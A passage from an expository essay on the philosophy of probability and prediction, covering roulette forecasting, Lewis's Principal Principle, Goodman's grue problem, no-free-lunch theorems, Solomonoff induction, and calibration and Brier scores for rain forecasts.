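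We can check this with a croupier who strongly favors longer distances. Suppose the frequency of each distance rises in a straight line from zero at the shortest to a maximum at the longest, and the wheel has 36 sectors, with the longest distances ending on black.

| Distances spread over | Stripes | Black | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a turn | 18 | 52.8% | 47.2% |
| 2 turns | 72 | 50.7% | 49.3% |
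| 10 turns | 360 | 50.1% | 49.9% |

The same reasoning gives each of 37 pockets a share of nearly 1/37. Two bettors will closely agree on this probability even if they disagree about the croupier, or if one treats all speeds as equally likely and the other treats all times as equally likely. This reasoning is a better basis for the 1/37 than indifference because it rests on how the wheel turns a push into a result. It also explains why the frequencies vary so little between croupiers.

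Small and Tse report that Poincaré thought the result held for any continuous spread of speeds. The spread must also be wide and smooth compared with the stripes, since a croupier who could always stop within one stripe would get the same colour every time. The argument shows that the details of the spread hardly matter, but it still depends on there being one, which the laws of motion alone do not provide.

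Thorp's computer used timing to narrow the wide range of distances the ball might travel. The remaining uncertainty was about a quarter of a turn, or ten pockets, so pockets near the middle of the predicted range were more likely to win than those at its edges. The computer would still have been almost useless for betting on red or black, because the colours alternate from pocket to pocket and an error of ten pockets covers many of each. A single timing can therefore greatly change the probability of a number while leaving the probability of red almost unchanged.

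### Does the wheel have a chance?

Propensity theorists hold that a set-up has its tendencies whatever anyone knows about it, so agreement between bettors is not enough for them. Popper proposed propensities partly to make sense of probabilities in quantum mechanics and in sequences with only a few trials. For roulette, the set-up might be a balanced wheel and a croupier who launches the ball, with a tendency of 1/37 towards each pocket. But a balanced wheel with a ball that took 0.8 seconds over its last revolution is also a set-up, with different tendencies. Hájek's complaint about propensities applies here, since someone has to decide which circumstances a repetition of the set-up must share.

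The American philosopher David Lewis wanted a chance that belongs to a single event at a particular time. Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, starts from how such a chance ought to affect our beliefs. If you are sure that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads at noon, you should believe to degree 50% that it will. You should still do so if you learn that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, provided that you somehow remain sure of the chance. Lewis called the general rule the Principal Principle:

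C(A | XE) = x

Here C is a reasonable person's degree of belief before any evidence, A is the event, X is the proposition that the chance of A at a certain time is x, and E is any admissible evidence. Evidence is admissible, roughly, if it bears on the event only by bearing on its chance. The record of past tosses is admissible, but a witness's report that the noon toss landed heads is not. Someone who is unsure of the chance should average the possible chances, weighted by how strongly they believe in each. In Lewis's example, a person who believes to degree 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, to degree 22% that it is 35% and to degree 51% that it is 80% should believe to degree 62% that the coin will land heads.

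We can use the principle to ask whether each number's chance was 1/38 when Shannon timed the ball. If it was, and timings of completed revolutions are admissible, a bettor who was sure of that chance should have ignored the timings. But bettors who used them could expect to gain 44%, which would be very strange if each number's chance had been 1/38.

A believer in chance can reply that chances change over time. Lewis imagines someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and chooses each turning by tossing a coin. The chance of reaching the centre by noon may be 42% at the start, fall to 26% after some unlucky turnings, and rise to 78% when the centre is near. In the same way, a number might have a chance of 1/38 before the launch and 0.04 with three revolutions to go. On this view, Thorp's computer tracked the chance as it changed, while the ordinary gambler was still using the chance from before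 the launch.

The reply works only if the launch was a matter of chance. If the state of the croupier's muscles and the air already determined the result, the chance was 0 or 1 all along, and both gamblers were describing their ignorance. Lewis thought ordinary coin tosses involve real chance, because air resistance depends partly on chemical bonds that form and break by chance. He was less sure that anyone could design a toss with a chance of exactly 50%, and suggested that readers who shared this doubt use radioactive decay as the example instead.

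### Chances that no information improves

Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen, and about 5.5% of a large collection of its atoms decays within a year. According to standard quantum theory, nothing distinguishes the atoms that will decay from those that won't. John Smith's age, lungs and birthplace all affected his prospects, but a tritium atom that has lasted fifty years is no more likely to decay next year than a new one. Tritium atoms are therefore the strongest candidate for a class that is homogeneous in Salmon's sense.

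Some versions of quantum theory build chance into the laws. The philosopher Barry Loewer describes one in which a system's quantum state changes in a fixed way, except that at any moment it has some chance of suddenly collapsing into a narrower one. He counts the values of such chances as "a matter of objective fact". Other versions are deterministic. In the physicist David Bohm's version, the exact positions of particles settle every outcome, but nobody can know them precisely enough to predict better than the usual quantum probabilities. The versions differ on whether 5.5% describes the atom or a permanent limit on our knowledge, and as Höltgen notes, experiments can't tell them apart. In both, no forecaster could improve on that figure by learning more.

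This probably does not help the gambler. Höltgen points out that to calculate the quantum chance of even a coin toss, we would need to know the complete initial quantum state and follow an enormous number of interactions. The result might be very different from any forecast we can make. So if the ball does have a chance of landing on 17 when it has three revolutions left, we have no reason to think it is 1/37 or 0.04.

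### Höltgen's dice

Höltgen concludes that all probabilities, including those in casinos, depend on a prediction method. A predictor is a function p that takes two inputs, an abstraction x of the situation and an event A, and returns the number p(x, A). A prediction method is a scheme, possibly unspoken, for choosing the predictor and constructing the abstraction. In a rain forecast, x is a set of measurements such as temperature and air pressure, and p is the computer model that turns them into a probability of rain.

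Höltgen's test case is a casino game with an 8-sided die and a 20-sided one. Nearly everyone would say that the probability of the highest face on both is 1/8 × 1/20, or 1/160. This calculation ignores the croupier's name, the surface of the table and the way the dice leave the hand, and keeps only the assumption that both dice are symmetrical. Someone who could measure the throws finely enough might use another abstraction and get another number, as Thorp and Shannon did with roulette. Following the philosopher Michael Strevens, Höltgen explains that we overlook this because most further information leaves gambling probabilities unchanged, and this stability makes them look like physical properties.

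Someone who believes in objective chance can accept that every forecast depends on a method without accepting that every chance does. Two thermometers built differently may give different readings for the same bath, but the bath still has a temperature. Similarly, differences between forecasts aren't enough to show that there is no true probability. Roulette provides a further reason to doubt that there is one, because forecasts move away from 1/37 as bettors learn more, and nothing suggests that they would settle at another value between 0 and 1. By contrast, the forecast that a tritium atom will decay within a year stays at 5.5% whatever anyone learns. Höltgen takes no side on whether the world is deterministic, and argues that we can do without true probabilities in either case. That is compatible with what we know about tritium, but the claim that probabilities depend on models is much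 more convincing for a die than for an atom.

Lewis's later work offers another reply, which would make 1/37 itself a chance. In 1994 he proposed that chances are those given by the best system of laws, meaning the one that best combines simplicity with strength. A short rule that gives each pocket 1/37 covers the results at every well-made wheel, so it might belong in such a system even if exact physics would predict each spin. Höltgen doubts that any one system is clearly the best.

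Allowing a chance of 1/37 alongside laws that determine each spin raises another problem. Meacham (2005), in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, argues that Lewis's theory is incompatible with the chances in statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains heat by the motion of molecules, and that philosophers do not agree on which evidence is admissible. If timings are admissible, then under the Principal Principle Shannon should stay at the official chance and give up a 44% gain. If they are not, he may use them, but then the person with the best information no longer uses the chance as a guide.

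Casinos can avoid the question by controlling what bettors know. Thorp noted that they had a perfect defence against his computer, refusing bets once the ball was moving. This resembles Dawid's suggestion that a statute could restrict a parole forecaster to a few approved facts. If betting closes before the ball moves, and the wheel is level and balanced, 1/37 for each number is the best forecast any bettor can make.

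## Green emeralds and grue emeralds

Jagger won at Monte Carlo by assuming that each wheel would keep behaving as it had during the five weeks when his assistants logged its numbers. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that continuing as before can mean several incompatible things. Every record contains many patterns, and patterns that fit the same past data can give different predictions for the next case.

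To show this, Goodman invented the word "grue". Paraphrases of his definition vary, but *Goodman's original definition of grue* gives his own wording, in which the word "applies to all things examined before t just in case they are green", and to other things just in case they are blue. The variable t is any chosen time, and "just in case" means "if and only if".

Let t be the end of 2030, and suppose that jewellers have examined 500 emeralds so far and found them all green. Since they examined all 500 before t, the emeralds are also all grue. A forecaster who projects "green" will expect an emerald first examined in 2031 to be green. One who projects "grue" will expect it to be grue, which means blue, since nobody examined it before t. Both forecasters rely on a frequency of 500 out of 500 from the same stones.

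A grue emerald need not change colour at t, because Goodman's definition depends on when someone examines the stone. If all emeralds were grue, those examined before t would be green, and the rest would have been blue all along.

Ruth's forecasters disagreed about which group to count her in, whereas the two emerald forecasters agree on the group but disagree about which property to project from it. Goodman also defined a group in the way he defined grue. His word "emerose" applies to emeralds examined before t and to roses examined later. Every emerose examined so far has been green, so someone who took emeroses as the reference class would expect the first rose examined in 2031 to be green.

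### Is grue artificial?

Goodman uses a companion word, "bleen", to answer the objection that "grue" is a trick word, made from two colours and a date, and that a forecaster should project only natural words. "Bleen" applies to things examined before t if they are blue and to other things if they are green. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" could define our colour words using theirs and a date, just as we define theirs using ours.

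| Starting from green and blue | Starting from grue and bleen |
|---|---|
| Grue: green if examined before t, otherwise blue | Green: grue if examined before t, otherwise bleen |
| Bleen: blue if examined before t, otherwise green | Blue: bleen if examined before t, otherwise grue |

For someone who starts from the words "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" has to mention the date t. Whether a definition mentions t depends on which words one starts from, so mentioning t cannot by itself show that a word is unfit for prediction.

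The British philosopher Richard Swinburne pointed to a difference that the table leaves out. We can tell that a stone is green by looking at it, whatever the date, but to tell whether it is grue we also need to know whether anyone examined it before t. This difference is real for creatures with eyes like ours, but it concerns how people recognise colours. The colour of an emerald still underground doesn't depend on which properties people find easy to check.

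Physics does not settle whether emeralds are green or grue either, because for any law that fits all past experiments, there is a rival that agrees with it until t and differs afterwards.

### Entrenchment and natural kinds

Goodman's solution relied on the history of the words. People have often used "green" in successful predictions and have almost never used "grue", so "green" is better entrenched. He thought that when two projections conflict, we should prefer the one with the better entrenched word.

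This rule describes quite well how people choose, and forecasters who share a language would choose alike. But under it, a community that had always spoken of grue should expect blue emeralds in 2031. Both communities would be applying the rule correctly to their own histories, and at least one would predict the wrong color.

Another American philosopher, Willard Van Orman Quine, appealed to natural kinds, groups whose members really resemble one another, such as chemical elements. Two green emeralds are more alike than a green emerald and a blue one that are both grue, so we should project "green". If the world does come divided into kinds, some reference classes are better than others regardless of anyone's language or interests.

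The kinds are hard to identify. Quine thought that people are born with a sense of similarity, and suggested that natural selection favoured those whose sense led to good predictions. That could explain why our predictions have worked so far. But all our ancestors lived before t, and a creature that sorted things by grue would have survived just as well as one that sorted them by green. Selection therefore gives no reason to prefer green when making predictions about 2031, unless we already assume that what worked before t will work after it.

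Huegerich (2025) looks at how a method produces its predictions. In an example from *A pragmatic justification for predictive methods*, a student weighs a dumbbell through the day and always gets three pounds. She could predict that it weighs "thrine" pounds, which means three until 11 p.m. and nine after that. To use this method she must check the clock, but before 11 p.m. the check never changes her prediction. Huegerich argues that the successes therefore count as successes of the simpler method of predicting three.

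This rules out "thrine" and "grue" for anyone who describes the methods as we do. Someone who thinks in terms of grue could say that predicting "green" is the method with the unnecessary clock check, because it means predicting "grue" until t and "bleen" afterwards. Huegerich can reply, as Swinburne does, that a method includes the steps for recognising its outcomes. Huegerich accepts that the proposal also requires someone to decide which past predictions are similar enough to count, which is the question Venn raised about John Smith.

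### What comes after 1, 2, 4, 8?

Statisticians meet the same problem whenever they fit a model. Gilboa and Samuelson (2011), in *Subjectivity in Inductive Inference*, ask for the number that follows 1, 2, 4, 8. Most people double the last number and say 16. But the formula

g(n) = −(1/3)n⁴ + (7/2)n³ − (73/6)n² + 18n − 8

also gives 1, 2, 4 and 8 for n = 1 to 4, and then gives 7. We can in fact get any fifth number we like. The expression c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) is zero for the first four values of n and 24c for the fifth, so adding it to the doubling rule changes nothing except the prediction.

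The clinic's smoking model, which gives smokers a probability of 0.6 and non-smokers 0.2, has rivals of this kind. One grue-like version gives the same probabilities until the end of 2030 and swaps them afterwards. Both versions fit the clinic's 400 patients equally well. Both also have two quantities estimated from the data, since the date was not estimated, so both have an AIC of 473.4. A court that used Cheng's method would therefore have no basis for choosing between them.

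Nobody would take the swapped model seriously, because we have reasons beyond the 400 records to think that smoking will still be harmful in 2031. In practice a modeller uses such background knowledge before fitting, when choosing which features to record and which kinds of formula to try.

### Three more emeralds

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved the no-free-lunch theorems in machine learning. He took them to mean that, on average over all the situations it might face, no method of learning from data is better than any other.

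Suppose people will examine three new emeralds after t, and each will be green (G) or blue (B), so there are eight possible colourings. One learner projects "green" and predicts GGG. Another projects "grue" and predicts BBB. A third follows some other rule and predicts GBG.

| Actual colours | Mistakes by GGG | Mistakes by BBB | Mistakes by GBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGG | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| GGB | 1 | 2 | 2 |
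| GBG | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| GBB | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| BGG | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| BGB | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| BBG | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| BBB | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Across the eight possible colourings, every learner makes no mistakes in one, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Each stone is green in four colourings and blue in the other four, so any prediction about it is wrong in half of them.

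Learning along the way doesn't help. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, consider someone who predicts each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, knowing how it was on earlier days. Over three days there are 128 possible learners, and each has the same spread of errors as the learners in the table.

The conclusion applies even to methods that seem absurd. Cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learners, sets aside part of the data and picks the learner that predicts it best. Anti-cross-validation picks the learner that predicts it worst, and it does just as well on Wolpert's average. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert compares two scientists who have the same favourite algorithms but choose among them differently, and concludes that we have no a priori basis for preferring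 one scientist's hypothesis to the other's.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the average because it counts all eight colourings as equally likely. If they were, nobody could learn anything, because the next emerald would be as likely to be blue as green however many green ones people had seen. They argue that Wolpert has to justify this weighting and has not done so.

Other weightings do allow learning. Suppose that t falls after someone has examined two of three emeralds. A forecaster might treat the possible numbers of green stones (0, 1, 2 or 3) as equally likely. GGG then has a probability of 1/4, and the three colourings with two green stones share another 1/4, so GGB has 1/12. After two green stones, the third is green with a probability of 3/4, which agrees with Laplace's rule of succession. A forecaster who instead treats the possible numbers of grue stones as equally likely will,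 after the same two stones, give a probability of 3/4 to grue, and so to blue. Wolpert's average doesn't apply to either forecaster, because each favours some patterns over others before seeing any stones. They favour different patterns, much as indifference over times and over speeds gave Shannon different answers about the roulette ball.

### Guarantees for a chosen set of rules

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a weaker result that does not depend on an average. For any method that turns data alone into predictions, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other method does well. They deny that this leaves standard learning methods without any justification, because most of these methods also use a model, a set of candidate rules supplied by the user. The method's guarantee is relative to that set.

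Suppose a clinic has m rules for predicting who will be admitted, and picks the one that made the fewest mistakes on its n past patients. On average, the error rate of the chosen rule on new patients will exceed that of the best rule in the set by at most

√(ln m / 2n)

With 1,000 rules and 400 patients, the bound is about 9 percentage points. With 40,000 patients, it is less than one point. It holds whatever the patients are like, as long as the old and new patients come independently from the same source. A clinic that picked the rule with the most mistakes on the old patients would get close to the worst rule in the set just as reliably. This is a good reason to pick the rule with the fewest mistakes instead, provided that both methods choose from the same set of rules.

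This result is objective in the limited sense that anyone can check the proof and it doesn't matter who applies the method. But if all 1,000 rules are poor, the best of them is poor too. According to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), no choice of model has a justification that holds in every situation.

The guarantee also gives no reason to prefer green to grue. The rule "green until t, blue afterwards" makes no more mistakes on the 500 emeralds than the rule "always green". The bound applies to new stones from the same source as the old ones, and stones examined after t do not come from that source. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that if we keep asking why a model is suitable, we soon reach the ordinary problem of why the past is a guide to the future.

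### Putnam's contrary sequence

In 1963 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no computer program can learn every pattern that a computer could produce, so a program cannot avoid the choice of a model by including them all. Putnam was criticising Carnap's inductive logic. He held that a universal method of prediction should eventually detect any computable pattern and should itself be computable, and he showed that no method can meet both conditions.

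No program can learn to predict every computable sequence of 0s and 1s. To prove this, suppose that a program reads any sequence of 0s and 1s and returns the probability, as a fraction, that the next digit will be 1. We build a sequence one digit at a time, running the program on the digits so far at each step. If it gives 1 a probability above 0.5, we write 0, and otherwise we write 1. The program never gives the digit that comes next a probability above 0.5, so it never learns the sequence. But the sequence is computable, because another program could follow the same steps and predict every digit.

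Laplace's rule gives a simple example. Before any digits it gives 1 a probability of 1/2, so we write 1. It then gives 1 a probability of 2/3, so we write 0. Next it gives 1/2 and we write 1, then 3/5 and we write 0. The sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 for ever. The pattern is easy to see, but Laplace's rule never gives the correct digit a probability above 1/2.

Unlike Wolpert's average, this result doesn't depend on treating all sequences as equally likely. Its practical importance is less clear. Gilboa and Samuelson, who prove a similar result, remark that it is odd to imagine the world simulating a forecaster's reasoning in order to refute it. They also show that a computable forecaster can learn to predict perfectly if the digits come from a program that always finishes within some fixed number of steps. Most simple statistical models without random error meet that condition.

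### Solomonoff's mixture

The American researcher Ray Solomonoff kept Putnam's first condition and gave up the second. In a 1964 paper he described forecasters that cover every computable pattern. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, begins with the simplest version, which is a weighted average of all computable forecasters. Each forecaster i starts with a weight wᵢ greater than 0, and the weights add up to at most 1. If forecaster i gives the whole record x a probability of μᵢ(x), the mixture gives it

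ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

The probability of the next observation is the probability of the record including that observation, divided by the probability of the record so far. This gives more weight to forecasters that have predicted the record well.

Suppose the mixture contains only three forecasters. One predicts with certainty that all emeralds are green and starts with a weight of 0.5. One predicts with certainty that all are grue and starts with 0.01. The third treats each stone as a coin toss between green and blue and starts with 0.49. After ten green stones before t, the coin-tossing forecaster's weight has shrunk by a factor of 1,024 relative to the other two, so it hardly affects the prediction. The green forecaster still has 50 times the weight of the grue one, because both predicted every stone correctly. The mixture therefore gives a 98% probability that the first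 stone after t is green. If the green and grue forecasters had started with each other's weights, that probability would be 2%.

If a computable process, whether deterministic or probabilistic, generates the observations, the full mixture's forecasts will converge to that process's probabilities with probability 1.

The other guarantee holds for every sequence, whatever generates it. Suppose a forecaster gets a penalty of −log₂ p whenever something happens to which it gave a probability of p. The penalty is then 1 unit for a forecast of 1/2 and zero for a correct forecast of 1. No term in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least wᵢμᵢ(x). The mixture's total penalty therefore never exceeds forecaster i's by more than −log₂ wᵢ. If a forecaster starts with a weight of 1/1024, the mixture will never fall more than 10 units behind it, even over a million observations.

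These guarantees hold for any positive weights, but the forecast for the next emerald depends on which weights we choose. Solomonoff based them on the length of computer programs. A program of n binary digits gets a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so simple patterns start with more weight than complicated ones. Many people see this as a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations.

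However, a program's length depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the choice of universal machine, a computer that can run every program. In our usual languages, the program for "grue" is longer than the program for "green" because it must also check a date. On a machine with grue and bleen built in, the program for "green" would be longer.

Solomonoff's supporters reply that a translator lets one machine run another's programs, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to any program. The added length matters little for very long records, but a translator of 1,000 digits can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Sterkenburg notes that for any particular record, the probabilities two machines give can differ by as large a factor as we like. He also doubts that simplicity explains the mixture's success, because its guarantees come from including every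 computable forecaster.

Nobody can compute the mixture either, because it learns every computable sequence and, by Putnam's argument, no computable method can do that. No procedure can list exactly those programs that always return an answer, so Solomonoff and the mathematician Leonid Levin, who made the theory rigorous, admitted programs that may never finish. We can then approach the mixture's probability for a record from below by running the programs for longer and longer. But a forecast is a ratio of two such probabilities, so it may go up or down as the approximation improves, and we can never tell how close we are to the right value.

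Legg (2006) writes in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that if the mixture were computable, we could well consider the problem of predicting sequences solved. Some researchers treat the mixture as an ideal that practical methods should approximate. But any computable approximation is a program, so Putnam's argument applies to it and it loses the universality that made the mixture attractive. Sterkenburg adds that any computable method counts as an approximation if we choose a suitable machine, so the advice to approximate the ideal rules out no computable method.

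*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) combines these two difficulties. Defenders answer the worry about the choice of machine by pointing out that different mixtures agree in the long run, and the worry about computability by pointing to approximations. But the approximations don't share this long-run agreement, so defenders can't give both answers.

Even an ideal forecaster would have to assume that the world is computable. In response to Dawid's 1985 theorem on computable calibration, the statistician Mark Schervish commented that nature, as far as he knew, is not subject to the computing limits that statisticians are.

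### When fit is the only criterion

The economists Gilboa and Samuelson ask whether a forecaster should try to be as objective as possible. They call a way of ranking theories purely objective if it depends only on the probabilities the theories assigned to past observations, and purely subjective if it doesn't depend on the data. A preference for simple theories is subjective in this sense, even if everybody shares it, because we can state it before seeing any data.

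In Gilboa and Samuelson's basic model, a forecaster predicts a series of 0s and 1s. Each theory makes a definite prediction at every step, and one of the theories is true. There are infinitely many theories, which can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and at least one fits any finite record. The forecaster always uses a theory that fits the record perfectly. When many theories do, she picks among them without favouring those that predict 0 or those that predict 1. Gilboa and Samuelson prove that in the long run she will be right only half the time. After any record, some of the theories that fit it predict 0 and others predict 1, just as "green" and "grue" lead to different predictions from t onwards, so fit alone gives her no reason to choose between them.

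If she breaks ties with a ranking she fixed in advance, she will eventually stop making mistakes. Suppose she always uses the highest-ranked theory that still fits, and the true theory is ranked 40th. Each mistake refutes the theory she was using, so she can make at most 39 mistakes before she reaches the true one.

Almost any ranking will do, provided that only finitely many theories rank at least as high as any given theory. Without that condition, a ranking can do worse than chance. For example, if a forecaster ranks theories by how early they predict a 1, infinitely many theories come ahead of "always 0". If the digits are all 0, she will wrongly predict 1 at every step.

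When observations contain random errors, the forecaster must also accept an imperfect fit. Suppose even the true theory is wrong 10% of the time. Some other theory will always match the whole record by luck, so a forecaster who insists on the best fit will keep switching from one lucky theory to another. She does better to choose the highest-ranked theory among those that have been right nearly 90% of the time over a long period.

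On this definition, the AIC is partly subjective, because its penalty for complexity doesn't depend on the outcomes. That is no reason for a court to reject it, since anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same answer. Gilboa and Samuelson acknowledge that general agreement about what is simple could provide some objectivity. They also note, citing Goodman, that simplicity depends on language.

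Their theorems concern averages over an endless series, and many rankings of hypotheses do equally well by that standard. A forecaster who ranks "all emeralds are green" first and one who ranks "all emeralds are grue" first will both have perfect records on the last day of 2030. They will disagree about the next stone, and one of them will be wrong, but a single mistake does not change the long-run average.

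## The rain forecast and the umbrella

The two emerald forecasters had identical records until the end of 2030. But most rival forecasters make different mistakes, so we can use those to compare them without deciding whether anyone knows the true probabilities. Meteorologists have long done this, because they forecast the same kind of event every day and soon learn whether they were right.

Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days in some town. Henry looks up the local average and announces a 30% probability of rain every day. Grace studies each morning's measurements and announces 10% on 60 days, 6 of which turn out wet, and 60% on the other 40, 24 of which turn out wet. Both forecasters are calibrated, since each probability they announce matches how often it rains on the days they announce it. But Henry's forecasts are nearly useless for choosing a day for a picnic.

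Some kinds of calibration are easy to fake. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes a method that forecasts a 0% chance of rain on the first day, then 100% after each wet day and 0% after each dry one. Over any period, the sum of these forecasts differs from the number of wet days by at most one. If wet and dry days alternate, starting with a wet one, the method is wrong every day, but its total is still right to within one day.

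Making each announced figure match how often it rains on the days it is announced is harder, and Oakes showed that no fixed method can guarantee it. But in 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who chooses her figures partly at random can guarantee it whatever the weather does, even if she knows nothing about it. Foster and Hart conclude in *Calibeating* (2022) that calibration alone is a poor test of expertise.

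### Sharpness and the Brier score

Grace's forecasts are sharper than Henry's, meaning that they lie further from the overall average and so differ more from case to case. Sharpness alone has no value, because a forecaster could achieve it by tossing a coin each morning and announcing 0% or 100%. Many statisticians therefore advise forecasters to be as sharp as they can while staying calibrated. Pohle (2020) points out in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* that this advice applies only to perfectly calibrated forecasts, which are rare in practice.

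The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, takes account of both qualities. With p for each forecast and e for each outcome (1 or 0), the score over N cases is

((p₁ − e₁)² + (p₂ − e₂)² + … + (p_N − e_N)²)/N

Lower is better. Henry scores 0.21 and Grace scores 0.15.

To see what the score measures, take all the cases that received the same forecast c, and let r be the share of them in which the event happened. Their average penalty is

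r(1 − c)² + (1 − r)c² = r(1 − r) + (c − r)²

The term (c − r)² measures miscalibration and is zero when the forecast matches the frequency. The term r(1 − r) depends only on how the forecaster sorted the cases, not on the probability she gave them. It is 0.25 when the event happens half the time and zero when it always or never happens.

The same equation shows why forecasters have no reason to exaggerate. If Grace believes the probability of rain is r, she expects the smallest penalty when she announces r. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

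As Hebling Vieira (2026) sets out in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, we can split the score further:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

Uncertainty is r(1 − r) for the whole population, and no forecaster can change it. Resolution is the variance of the outcome rates across the groups that receive different forecasts. For a calibrated forecaster, it equals the variance of the forecasts, so it measures their sharpness. The table gives the breakdown for the clinic's models, if we treat its 400 patients as the whole population.

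| Model | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No features | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Exercise only | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Smoking only | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Smoking only, but 0.9 for every smoker | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.045 | 0.245 |

The last row is for the overconfident forecaster who expected 180 admissions among 200 smokers, assuming she gives non-smokers the correct probability of 0.2. She sorts the patients exactly as the smoking model does, but she scores worse than a forecaster who ignores smoking.

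Anyone who keeps records can repair miscalibration. Foster and Hart prove that replacing each forecast with the event's frequency after earlier forecasts of the same figure lowers the Brier score in the long run by at least the miscalibration. This works even if the weather follows no stable pattern. There is no similar repair for Henry, because he gives the same forecast every day and his records can't be used to distinguish wet days from dry ones.

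### Does more information always help?

In a population whose rates we know, an extra feature can never worsen the best achievable score. Take a group in which the event happens at rate r. The best single forecast for everyone in it is r, with a score of r(1 − r). Now suppose a new feature splits the group into a share w with rate a and a share 1 − w with rate b. The best forecasts are then a and b, and the average score is

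w·a(1 − a) + (1 − w)·b(1 − b) = r(1 − r) − w(1 − w)(a − b)²

The last term is a product of squares and shares, so it is never negative. The score therefore falls, or stays the same if the two rates are equal. Splitting Ruth's group by family history gives 40 patients with a rate of 0.8 and 60 with a rate of 0.3, which lowers the group's best score from 0.25 to 0.19.

The result holds for any proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score. A forecaster with more information can always ignore the extra part, so her best forecasts must do at least as well. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) gives a general proof and shows that the score improves unless the extra information leaves the forecasts unchanged. We can therefore rank the smoking model below the model with both features without assuming that either gives Ruth's true risk.

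Real forecasters have to estimate the rates, and this can reverse the ranking. An estimate from n records adds, on average, about r(1 − r)/n to the score on new cases. Suppose a group has two equal halves with rates of 0.45 and 0.55. Splitting it lowers the best achievable score by 0.0025. A single estimate from all n records adds about 0.25/n to the score, while separate estimates from n/2 records each add about 0.5/n. The extra 0.25/n is greater than 0.0025 when n is below about 100, so a clinic with 40 records would forecast better if it ignored the difference between the halves. Venn's forecaster faced the same trade-off when he dropped some of John Smith's rarer attributes.

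### When to carry an umbrella

Höltgen uses the choice of whether to carry an umbrella to show what forecasts are for. Carrying one on a dry day causes you 1 unit of annoyance, and getting wet without one causes 3. If the probability of rain is p, the expected annoyance is 1 − p if you carry the umbrella and 3p if you leave it at home. The two are equal at p = 0.25, so carrying it is better whenever the forecast is higher than that.

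Henry always forecasts a 30% chance of rain, so someone who relies on him carries an umbrella every day and loses 70 units, one for each dry day. Someone who relies on Grace leaves the umbrella at home on the 60 days when Grace forecasts 10%, gets wet on 6 of them and loses 18 units. On the other 40 days, this person carries it and loses 16 units, one for each dry day. The total loss is 34 units, less than half the loss from relying on Henry.

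She could have worked out the 34 before the 100 days began, if she knew how often Grace would announce each figure. Grace's forecasts imply 60 × 0.1 = 6 soakings and 40 × 0.4 = 16 dry days with an umbrella. Höltgen proves that this works in general. Write u(1) for the value you get from a case if the event happens and u(0) for the value if it does not. The total you actually receive is the sum over all cases of

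e·u(1) + (1 − e)·u(0)

and the total you would predict is the same sum with the forecast p in place of the outcome e. The two totals are equal if the forecasts are calibrated on every set of cases with the same u(1) and on every set with the same u(0).

We can prove this by grouping the cases by u(1). Each group contributes to the total its u(1) times the number of events in it, and by assumption the forecasts in the group add up to that number. The same holds for cases grouped by u(0), and adding up all the groups gives the result. You need to know only how many events each group contains, not which cases they are.

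This condition is weaker than calibration for each announced figure. Suppose Grace had announced 50% on 20 of her high-risk days and 70% on the other 20, and it had rained on 14 of the first 20 and 10 of the rest. Those forecasts are miscalibrated, but they still imply 24 wet days among the 40, so they give the correct total for someone who carries an umbrella above 25%. They would mislead someone whose threshold was 60%. A forecaster who is calibrated for each figure serves people with any threshold, as long as the drawbacks of carrying an umbrella and of getting wet don't change from day to day. If umbrellas are useless in high wind, the forecasts must also be calibrated separately on windy and calm days.

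### Choosing where to be calibrated

This result shows how the user's purpose can settle the choice of method, as Höltgen holds. The reference class problem becomes a choice of the groups in which forecasts should be calibrated. The user groups together the cases that matter equally and looks for a method that is likely to predict the right number of events in each group. If an emergency admission costs the clinic the same for every patient, its manager needs a method that gets the total number of admissions right. If admissions of smokers cost more, the method must also get the number of admissions among smokers right.

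That is a good answer for the manager, but it doesn't help the clinic choose among its four models, because all of them give the correct total, even the one without features. They differ in resolution, which determines how much the clinic could improve its decisions by treating patients differently. Höltgen accepts that calibration can't be the only criterion. In the extreme case, someone who wanted to compare every possible pattern of carrying and not carrying an umbrella over 100 days would need forecasts that were calibrated for each pattern, and only perfect forecasts of 0 and 1 would meet that requirement.

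Perdomo and Recht are more sceptical of calibration. They think it is useful mainly for communication, because it gives everyone the same way to read "a 30% chance of rain", and that beyond this it "doesn't mean much". In their example, a forecast of 1/2 for every digit of a random string with as many 1s as 0s is calibrated but doesn't help anyone make a decision.

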